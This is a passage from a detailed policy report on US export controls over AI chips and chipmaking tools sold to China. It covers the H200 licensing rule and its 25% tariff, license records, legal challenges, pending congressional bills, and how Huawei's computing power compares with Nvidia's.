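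The committee has had more trouble with Lutnick. He agreed to testify on December 10, then withdrew, and the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to subpoena him. *Lutnick Agrees to Public Testimony on Nvidia Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott also ordered the Commerce Department to keep all its records on Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. Lutnick then offered a sworn interview, and after criticism of the closed format he agreed to a public hearing on December 17. A White House official denied that the administration had told him not to appear, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'*.

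Scott has also asked Kessler to testify. Kessler could explain what he told Teter in August 2025. Lutnick should be able to tell senators whether the committee his department chairs voted on Megaspeed before November 2026, and whether Commerce approved the shipments to Speedmatrix.

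## Licensed H200 sales and the 25% payment

While the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China, it began licensing Nvidia to sell chips there directly. The government asked for 15% of the proceeds from the H20, the weak chip that Nvidia made for China, and later for 25% on the much stronger H200.

### From the H20 to the H200

The administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again, but it withheld the licenses. According to the Tax Policy Center, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to the 15% payment with President Trump on August 6, and the Commerce Department approved the licenses two days later. Trump recalled telling Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something" (The UnPopulist, *Trump's Unconstitutional Demand to Chipmakers to Fork Over Profits to Uncle Sam*). Reason (2025)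 reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal "the model and the beta test" and said he could see it spreading to other industries.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25%. The same day, prosecutors made public Operation Gatekeeper, their case against people who had smuggled H100s and H200s to China. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, protested in a letter that the Justice Department had just called such chips "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, almost seven times that of the H20, and faster memory than either.

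Nvidia pressed officials to act quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that in January Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told more than a dozen officials writing the export terms that he had met Trump and Huang. "He wants this to go fast," Teter said, apparently meaning the president.

### What the January 2026 rule allows

The rule took effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The table uses the manufacturers' published bandwidth figures.

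| Chip | TPP (must be under 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (must be under 6,500) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X falls only 0.4% below the TPP limit, so BIS probably set the limit to fit products it already wanted to allow. To qualify, a chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Morgan Lewis takes this to exclude chips designed only for export, which would seem to leave out the H20 even though it is far weaker than the MI325X.

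BIS also limited the volume. For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the TPP that American customers have received for use in the United States since the product first shipped. If American customers had received 2 million H200s for domestic use, Nvidia could send China 1 million. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the cap would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Because the cap counts all past American sales, a chip that sold well for years has a large allowance even if Americans are now replacing it.

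The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment in the United States. The test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application states, but it cannot show who will use them.

BIS relies mainly on the exporter and the buyer to control who uses the licensed H200 chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, describe the buyer's security and customer checks, and list any remote users in China and seven other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips may not give undisclosed users models trained on those chips without permission. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can verify much of this inside China, where a buyer can move chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell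 company.

Under the rule, a company in Beijing can get case-by-case review for H200s delivered to Beijing, but its subsidiary in Spain still faces a presumption of denial, even though American officials could inspect a data center in Spain far more easily. Case-by-case review also applies only to chips exported from the United States, so Nvidia cannot use it to ship H200s directly from Taiwan.

### How the tariff collects the 25%

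Because the chips pass through the United States, the government can collect the 25% payment as an import tariff. Trump imposed this tariff a day before the rule took effect, on a narrow group of advanced chips that includes the H200 and MI325X. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, government use and most other domestic purposes. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the tariff as applying to chips not intended for use in the United States.

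A licensed H200 therefore goes through these steps:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. The seller brings it into the United States for testing and pays a tariff of 25% of its value.
3. The laboratory checks a sample from the shipment.
4. The seller exports the chip to China under its license.

The United States often refunds import duties on goods that are later exported, a practice called drawback. The White House ruled out drawback for this tariff because it would have refunded the payment on almost every chip the tariff was meant to cover. The government therefore keeps the 25% payment, which is $7,500 on a chip worth $30,000.

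### The license records

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's records of applications to sell AI chips to China. ECRA allows the committee to publish such records if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest. Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3.4 million chips since December 2025, and by May 11 BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications. Delivering all the approved chips would have added between 880,000 and 1.16 million H100e, depending on the mix of H200s and MI325Xs. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the AI compute smuggled into China through 2025.

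Almost a third of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) gives the dates they were added to the list.

| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list since |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
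| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |
| Total | 272,000 | |

Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India (2026). His criticism is weaker for three of the companies, because the Pentagon had not yet listed them when BIS approved the sales. It still applies to Tencent, which was already listed and accounts for more than half of the 272,000 chips. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List, and the January rule excludes only military users as BIS defines them, so BIS could approve sales to Tencent without breaking its own rule. But BIS has not publicly explained why it approved them despite the Pentagon's listing.

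The records also raise doubts about the customer checks. Every application rated the risk of diversion as "low". Yet Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Representative Brian Mast, called fake. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses. Nvidia also applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall, a Hong Kong company. RedState, citing the Times and a research firm, reports that New Century Lettall has family ties to Megaspeed's former chief executive and belongs to a group that also makes parts for Chinese missiles. A reviewer who looked into the buyers would have had reason to question the "low" ratings, although these findings do not prove that anyone planned to divert chips.

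The total probably rose after May. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported in July that a unit of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, was among the latest companies to win approval.

### Why so few chips arrived

In February 2026 the head of export enforcement at Commerce told the House that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler said the company had shipped "very few" by July, according to the South China Morning Post. In August, The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported that these first shipments made up less than 1% of $89 billion in quarterly data center revenue. That is under $890 million, or fewer than 30,000 chips at $30,000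 each. The government's 25% would have been at most about $220 million, compared with $6.6 billion if sellers had shipped every chip approved by May.

Beijing was a large part of the reason. In May it still had not formally approved H200 imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). Tang and Tran describe reports that Chinese officials approved imports selectively, told companies to buy foreign chips only when strictly necessary, and sometimes required them to buy Chinese chips as well under a "70:30" ratio. Tang and Tran expect China to use the H200 as a temporary bridge while its own production grows. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

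By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped the sales. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) quotes a company statement that confirms the halt but gives no reason. Weak demand under Beijing's restrictions would explain it, and so would the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed, which had made any sale to China politically damaging. Either way, the H200 licenses added little to China's computing power, mostly for reasons other than American policy.

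### The case for selling and the case against

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the rule and presented the sales as a way to strengthen national security. The argument is that Chinese developers who can buy good American chips have less reason to move their software to Huawei's, so Huawei loses orders that would help it improve. The United States also keeps its best chips, earns revenue, and can see who is buying. The study of the 2007 export rule gives this argument some support, because it found that Chinese firms that lost access to American goods sharply raised their research spending.

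Licensed sales might also take business from smugglers. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, while a licensed H200 costs about 1.25 times that price even if the buyer bears the whole tariff. But Chinese companies cannot buy Blackwells this way, and Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

Critics think the sales give China what it lacks most. Before his committee voted to restrict the sales, Mast said the issue was "the future of military warfare". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an AI company that competes with Chinese developers, compared the policy to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The Business Times' *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority* reports both remarks. Witnesses at a House hearing in January were less worried about China's overall position but also warned that more American chips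 could speed up its AI and military work, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

The critics' best argument is that if Chinese chipmakers can already sell everything they produce, H200s add to China's computing power without taking many sales from Huawei. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a report that advanced chips were so scarce in China that the government was rationing the output of SMIC, the country's leading foundry. The shortage could ease as Chinese production grows, and software habits might then keep some buyers with Nvidia. But that would require Beijing to let companies stay dependent on American chips, and its import restrictions suggest that it won't.

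During the H20 dispute, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the Select Committee, had proposed a compromise that would allow sales only of chips slightly better than the best China could mass-produce, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving China much that it could not build itself. Moolenaar thought the H20 was already too powerful by that standard, so the H200 would have failed it easily.

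### Whether a payment undermines a security rule

Christopher Padilla, a former export control official, said the H20 deal "seems like bribery or blackmail, or both". A payment of $7,500 per chip does not reduce any danger that H200s in China pose to the United States, and if they pose none, the government has no security reason to withhold a license from a seller who refuses to pay.

A defender of the payment could compare it to a pollution tax, which allows some harm but charges for it. A good pollution tax rises with the damage. The rate is higher for the H200 than for the H20, which is the right direction, but the government has published no estimate of the harm from either chip. The rate is also the same whether the buyer is a carmaker such as BYD or has links to a missile supplier.

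The discretion view, which holds that a government may relax a control for a good enough return, does not fit the H200 sales well either. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for a concession from China, but in return for allowing H200 sales it gets money from an American company, and China does not have to concede anything.

The administration has a better defense if the security conditions alone justify the sales and the payment is a separate revenue measure. The 25% does not appear in BIS's rule, and an exporter could get a license for a qualifying chip made in the United States without paying the tariff. By May, BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, which suggests that willingness to pay did not guarantee a license, though some applications may still have been pending.

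This defense holds only if BIS would approve a safe sale without the payment and refuse an unsafe one even with it. By Trump's account of the H20 talks, he made the payment part of the bargain, which is evidence against the first condition. The approvals for Tencent and the doubtful "low" ratings are evidence against the second. The Progressive Policy Institute argued during the H20 dispute that such decisions need impartial analysis and objective security criteria. BIS could answer the charge most simply by publishing that analysis for the H200.

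The payment also gives the government a reason to approve more licenses. At $30,000 a chip, licensed sales of 100,000 H200s would bring in $750 million, more than the $450 million the administration requested for all of BIS in fiscal year 2027. The money goes to the Treasury, so BIS officials don't gain directly, but they work for a president who treats the revenue as an achievement.

Selling licenses does not excuse the people in the Gatekeeper case, who used false papers to avoid every check. A licensed seller must at least name the buyer and accept a volume cap. The license sales do make the case harder to prosecute, because the argument that the H200 is too dangerous for China is less convincing when another part of the government is taking a quarter of the chip's value. Prosecutors can still argue that the defendants broke the law.

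### The objections under ECRA and the Constitution

Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export license. The H20 deal seemed to break this rule openly, since Nvidia would pay in return for licenses. Kendler, a lawyer and former official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process.

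The tariff separates the payment from the license application. Customs collects the money under a trade law, and BIS considers the license under ECRA. Dong's *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) calls this a difference of form, because the government has only changed where it collects the charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it debatable whether the tariff is a fee charged "in connection with" the application. Those words could cover a fee imposed under another law. But the tariff does not match the licenses exactly, because it might also apply to a few chips for domestic use and would not apply to American-made chips sold to China.

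The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". For the H20, the government could argue that the clause did not apply, because many of the chips went to China from Taiwan and never left an American state, as CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* points out. That argument is not available for the H200, because the government had the chips brought to the United States for testing. This made it possible to call the payment an import tariff, but it also made the chips American exports.

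Courts look at what a tax does as well as what the government calls it. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports because both were closely tied to exporting. But it has allowed a general income tax on a company whose business was mainly exporting. The H200 tariff looks more like the insurance tax, since almost every domestic use is exempt and the chips would not enter the United States if BIS did not require them to be tested there.

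The government may charge exporters a "user fee" for a service, but the amount must be roughly proportionate to the service. A charge based on a chip's value is hard to defend as a user fee, because testing an expensive chip costs the government no more than testing a cheap one. Here, a private laboratory does the testing and charges its own fee.

The tariff rests on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. This is a firmer legal basis than the H20 deal had. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the power includes charging license fees on imports. In February 2026 the Court ruled that a different law, on economic emergencies, did not authorize tariffs, but it noted that Section 232 does.

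The dispute is over whether this tariff actually adjusts imports. Commerce found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips to meet domestic demand, but the tariff exempted nearly all the chips that meet it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the government may be adjusting imports in order to collect a tariff, when the law allows it to use a tariff to adjust imports. Supporters can reply that the tariff encourages companies to make chips for export in the United States, and that courts have usually given presidents some leeway under Section 232.

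The objection based on the ban on license fees is probably the strongest, because Congress wrote the ban specifically for export licenses and in broad terms. No court appears to have interpreted it, and the companies that pay have little reason to sue.

### Review by Congress under the AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act, part of the package that lawmakers plan to add to the annual defense bill, would let Congress see licenses before BIS issues them. Mast's June 2026 amendment to the House version, a detailed draft that may differ from the final text, would require BIS to send two committees the application and proposed license at least 30 days before approving a sale to China, or 60 days in late summer. Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days.

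A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. A president who wants a sale would presumably veto a resolution against it. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member votes, an override needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. Requiring Congress to approve each license before it took effect would be a much stronger check, but it would slow every sale.

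The certifications may restrain BIS more than the vote. Officials would have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer has supported, or will support, China's military or intelligence services, and that the sale would not reduce the American lead in total computing power. They would also have to hand over the analysis behind both claims. It is hard to see how anyone could sign the first certification for Tencent while the Pentagon lists it as a military company. Congress would also learn about such a sale beforehand, whereas the public saw the H200 records six months after the approvals.

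The June text would cancel all existing licenses for covered chips, including those for H200s. BIS would have to refuse new ones until two weeks after Commerce gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, and the text sets no deadline for that strategy. Chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which include the Blackwells, would be banned, as would many weaker data center chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026. A new chip as weak as the H20 would fall just under the ban's limits, but its fast memory would make it subject to the license requirement and review by Congress. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the December version as banning Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

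The bill would also let American companies that met security standards send chips they own to most countries without a license, as long as they kept most of their computing power in the United States. Sacks opposed the bill anyway, and some of Trump's supporters called it a way to undermine the president's authority.

The license provisions in the June text do not mention the 25% payment. If the bill becomes law in that form, Congress will be able to review who buys American chips, but it will not have decided whether the government may charge for a license.

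## Chipmaking tools, Huawei and the other suppliers

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips can buy Huawei's instead. Huawei designs these chips and increasingly relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make them. SMIC prints them on Dutch machines and uses other tools from Japan and the United States. The three governments restrict these tools differently, so a repair that is illegal for an American company can be legal for a Japanese one.

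### What lithography machines do

A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer, which the chipmaker later cuts into chips. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and cost $150 million to $400 million each. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use 193 nanometers, and the best of them, immersion machines, sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML makes all the EUV machines and about 90% of the immersion machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

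The Netherlands has banned exports of EUV machines to China since 2019. But a chipmaker can get finer patterns from an immersion machine by exposing the same layer of a chip two, three or four times. This method, called multi-patterning, takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC used it to make and sell "7-nanometer" chips in 2022. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's next process, at 5 nanometers, costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and that as few as 20% of the chips may work.

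### What each country's companies may sell and repair

Chinese chipmakers legally bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to a congressional investigation described in ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. The table shows how much the main suppliers depended on China that year, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). It also shows whether they may service tools in Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

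| Home country | Company | China's share of 2024 revenue | May it service tools in advanced Chinese factories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Applied Materials | 36% | No |
| Netherlands | ASML | 36% | Yes |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron | Up to 44% | Yes |

The information on servicing comes from ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which adds that two other American companies, KLA and Lam Research, face the same ban as Applied Materials. A Tokyo Electron engineer can therefore repair an etching tool at a SMIC factory, while Lam Research cannot repair its own tools there. The tools do similar work, and the companies are treated differently only because of where they are based.

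The sales rules have been uneven too. As Washington tightened its controls on American toolmakers, ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to Chinese companies that the US had restricted, according to The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies*. Five companies that Washington had restricted over military ties were among the top 30 customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, including the American ones, so the American toolmakers had not lost the Chinese market. The investigation's report, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, found that BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 and then granted licenses to sell it tools.

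Part of the difference came from timing. The three governments reportedly reached an informal agreement in January 2023 to restrict some lithography tools. But the Netherlands did not extend its controls to more immersion machines and to measuring tools until September 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute says this gave Chinese companies two years to stockpile. ASML has since become less dependent on China, which accounted for 29.1% of its sales in 2025 and is expected to account for about 20% in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Dutch rules may have caused some of this fall, but so may the earlier stockpiling.

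### The Applied Materials and Cadence settlements

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has imposed large penalties on American companies for selling to restricted Chinese buyers. Its *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) announced the second-largest penalty in the agency's history. In 2021 and 2022, Applied Materials shipped about $126 million of ion implanters to a company on the Entity List without a license. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied Materials sent them to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to China. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the maximum the law allows.

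According to Kharon, a trade-risk research company, the customer was SMIC, and Applied Materials used the Korean route because it worried that waiting for licenses could put $1 billion a year in sales at risk. It believed that a machine "substantially transformed" in Korea would no longer count as American. Tariff law has a test like that, but the export regulations do not. BIS accepted that the company had misread the law, and Applied Materials (2026) calls it a misunderstanding. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action. BIS was licensing tool sales to SMIC in those years, so Applied Materials might have received permission for some of the same machines if it had waited.

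The wrongdoing was clearer at Cadence, the chip-design software company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) reports that Cadence sold $45.3 million of design tools and technology to China's National University of Defense Technology through an alias, the "Central South CAD Center". The university develops supercomputers for military and nuclear weapons work. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was. It also agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025).

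Manufacturing Dive reports a third case, in which the American foundry GlobalFoundries paid a $500,000 penalty in 2024 for shipping $17.1 million of wafers to an affiliate of SMIC.

| Company | Value of the goods | BIS penalty | Penalty as a multiple of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | $95 million | 2.1 |
| GlobalFoundries | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 0.03 |

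BIS penalized Applied Materials, which misread the rules, at nearly the same rate as Cadence, which hid its customer. Prosecutors did distinguish between the two, bringing a criminal case only against Cadence. The rate for GlobalFoundries was about 70 times lower than for the other two. BIS can reduce a penalty when a company reports itself or cooperates. In an interview with Kharon, export control specialist Fisher-Owens attributed the Applied Materials penalty to conduct with "no real mitigation". Fisher-Owens also thought that BIS had considered the company's size, because big companies may ignore small fines.

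BIS also punishes foreign companies. In January 2026 it fined the German company Exyte $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had dealt with SMIC. But the companies that pay fines tend to have known addresses, proper accounts and a lot of business to lose in the United States. A broker who sends servers to China through shell companies has none of these and is harder to fine even after a worse offense, mostly because American law has limited reach. BIS has not published its reasons for the delay over Megaspeed, but it did publish its reasons for these penalties, so outsiders can at least argue about whether the amounts were fair.

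The penalties could not stop SMIC from getting tools, because it could buy many of them legally. Applied Materials paid $252 million for selling to SMIC, while its Dutch and Japanese competitors were free to sell SMIC other machines.

### What older machines can print

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that these lawful sales are the biggest hole in the controls:

1. Immersion machines with multi-patterning can make AI chips close to the leading generation.
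2. Current rules mostly restrict particular buyers, or depend on what a buyer says it will make.
3. Chinese companies can therefore buy the machines for ordinary chips and use them for advanced ones.
4. China already has enough machines to print as many chips as Huawei needs.
5. The United States and its allies should restrict the machines by what they can do, for the whole of China, and stop servicing the ones already there.

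For the fourth step, they estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the 129 immersion machines that ASML shipped in 2024. Each can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. A 7-nanometer chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, of which a dozen or so need repeating, so each wafer takes roughly 100 exposures. If immersion machines did all of them, one year's purchases could process

90 × 2,400,000 ÷ 100 ≈ 2.2 million wafers a year.

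The American Enterprise Institute puts it at "several million", which is possible if older machines print the coarser layers. Both figures assume that the machines never stop, so the real number must be much lower.

Even so, Huawei needs very little of this capacity. Its reported target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. If about 150 dies fit on a wafer and a fifth of them work, each wafer yields 30, and Huawei would need about 53,000 wafers, or 5.3 million exposures. Two or three machines could do that running constantly, or perhaps five at a realistic pace. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese factories are thought to have more than 300 of the DUV machines they bought after losing access to EUV.

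The calculation supports the claim that China has enough machines for Huawei's AI chips, which weakens the case for a ban on new sales. Huawei could expand its AI chip production several times over with the machines already in China. A ban would have done much more in 2022. It could still slow Chinese chipmakers over several years, because they also need the machines for phone processors and memory. Restricting servicing could have a faster effect.

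### How the MATCH Act would press the allies

The MATCH Act, part of the chip package that lawmakers plan to add to the annual defense bill, reflects much of this argument. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, one part would ban sales of immersion machines anywhere in China, and the other would name five Chinese companies in the law itself: Huawei, SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the foundry Hua Hong. BIS would have to presume denial for tools, parts and technical support going to any of their factories. New subsidiaries would be covered automatically, whereas BIS now has to judge them one at a time.

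These rules would bind American companies at once, and the bill gives allied governments time to adopt matching ones. The Senate version works as follows:

1. American officials negotiate with the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries for 150 days.
2. They can extend the talks once, by up to 90 days.
3. If an ally still hasn't aligned its rules, officials certify that diplomacy has run out and that more delay would harm national security.
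4. The Commerce Department then has to restrict the foreign tools itself, through the foreign direct product rule.

Allies could write their own rules, since the bill, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, accepts any policy with "the same practical effect". The threat behind the deadline is credible because ASML depends on American parts, including light sources made by Cymer, a California company it owns. In theory, Washington could fine ASML, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

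Negotiators changed the bill's servicing rule in December 2026. Eastland reports that the bill would no longer ban ASML and Tokyo Electron outright from servicing restricted tools, but they would need American permission. The effect of the change will depend on how many licenses BIS grants. Before the change, ChinaTalk expected the administration to do no more than the law required.

### The allies' objections

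Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported on December 4 that Jetten would appeal directly to Congress.

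They object partly on grounds of legitimacy, because ASML would have to obey a law passed by a legislature that Dutch voters don't elect. The bill's defenders can answer that the United States has a fair claim over machines containing American parts, and that the Dutch get several months to write their own rules first. But an ally is not negotiating on equal terms if Congress has already chosen the result it must reach. CoCom's members, by contrast, agreed on their lists unanimously.

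Šefčovič also said there was "no leakage" under European controls. That may be true of machines European rules forbid, but the dispute is about machines they allow.

The allies have a stronger complaint about Nvidia. IO+ notes that critics see American companies winning exemptions while ASML faces a ban. BIS had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for sale to China by May 2026, and these could add computing power there sooner than new lithography machines could. Congress can reply that the same legislative package would ban the best American chips and cancel the existing licenses. That answers the favoritism complaint only if the chip ban passes too and officials enforce both.

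The bill could also cost ASML $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue and put as much as $9 billion in total Chinese sales at risk, according to estimates cited by IO+. China might respond by restricting raw materials further. Under decrees that Beijing issued in 2026, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it backs out of a contract because of another country's sanctions, so China could penalize ASML for complying with the bill.

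Supporters present the bill as a matter of fairness to American toolmakers. Representative Jefferson Shreve, quoted in the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, said that it "ensures fairness for American companies in this field". The servicing gap supports this argument, because Applied Materials and its American competitors gave up work that their foreign rivals kept, and China's factories stayed open.

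Nobody knows how much a servicing ban would hurt those factories. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the tools to stop working within a year, because ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at the factories all the time. But most of those engineers are Chinese and could take jobs with SMIC. Parts would probably be a bigger problem, because lithography machines' lasers wear out and it is unclear whether Cymer and its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton could still send new ones. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply a substitute.

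Others object because they want the president to keep room to bargain. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece in a pro-Trump newsletter, argues that private persuasion already works. It notes that American officials showed the Dutch prime minister an intelligence assessment during Trump's first term, and that the first EUV machine sold to China never shipped. That was a clear success without a statute. Persuasion worked less well for immersion machines, which China was buying throughout the negotiations.

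ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, replies that Beijing will copy the machines whatever happens and "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market". China's progress so far varies by tool. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies are at or near the frontier in the etching and deposition tools that advanced chips need. But after seven years without EUV machines, China has not produced a replacement, and Epoch AI thinks one is unlikely before 2030.

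### Huawei's shipments and its computing power

People disagree about chips in the same way. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to a report by the market research firm IDC that Reuters saw (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000, which left it with 34% of the market. Huawei had 28%, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon together had another 19%.

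Jensen Huang has said that the controls forced an American company to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. The IDC figures partly support this, though Beijing also made Chinese companies seek approval before importing Nvidia chips. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted. Nvidia shipped hardly any H200s in those months, so most of the 678,000 were probably weaker models or smuggled chips.

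Counting chips makes Huawei look much closer to Nvidia than it is. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated how much computing power each company would produce for all its customers that year:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average computing power per chip (H100e) | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total computing power (H100e) | 880,000 | 23 million |

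Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast at arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The practical gap is probably wider because Nvidia's software makes better use of its hardware. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

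Memory was the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. AI chips work best with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so data reaches it quickly. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory.

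If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's.

If memory is scarcer than logic dies, the MATCH Act's provisions on CXMT may do more to limit Huawei than the ban on lithography sales to SMIC. CXMT makes most of China's HBM, and analysts expect it to go from using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. To expand that much, CXMT needs new tools as well as servicing for its old ones.

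Huawei uses the chips together in its data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the data center has about 81,000 H100e, uses 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. Its estimated computing power is 7% of that of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

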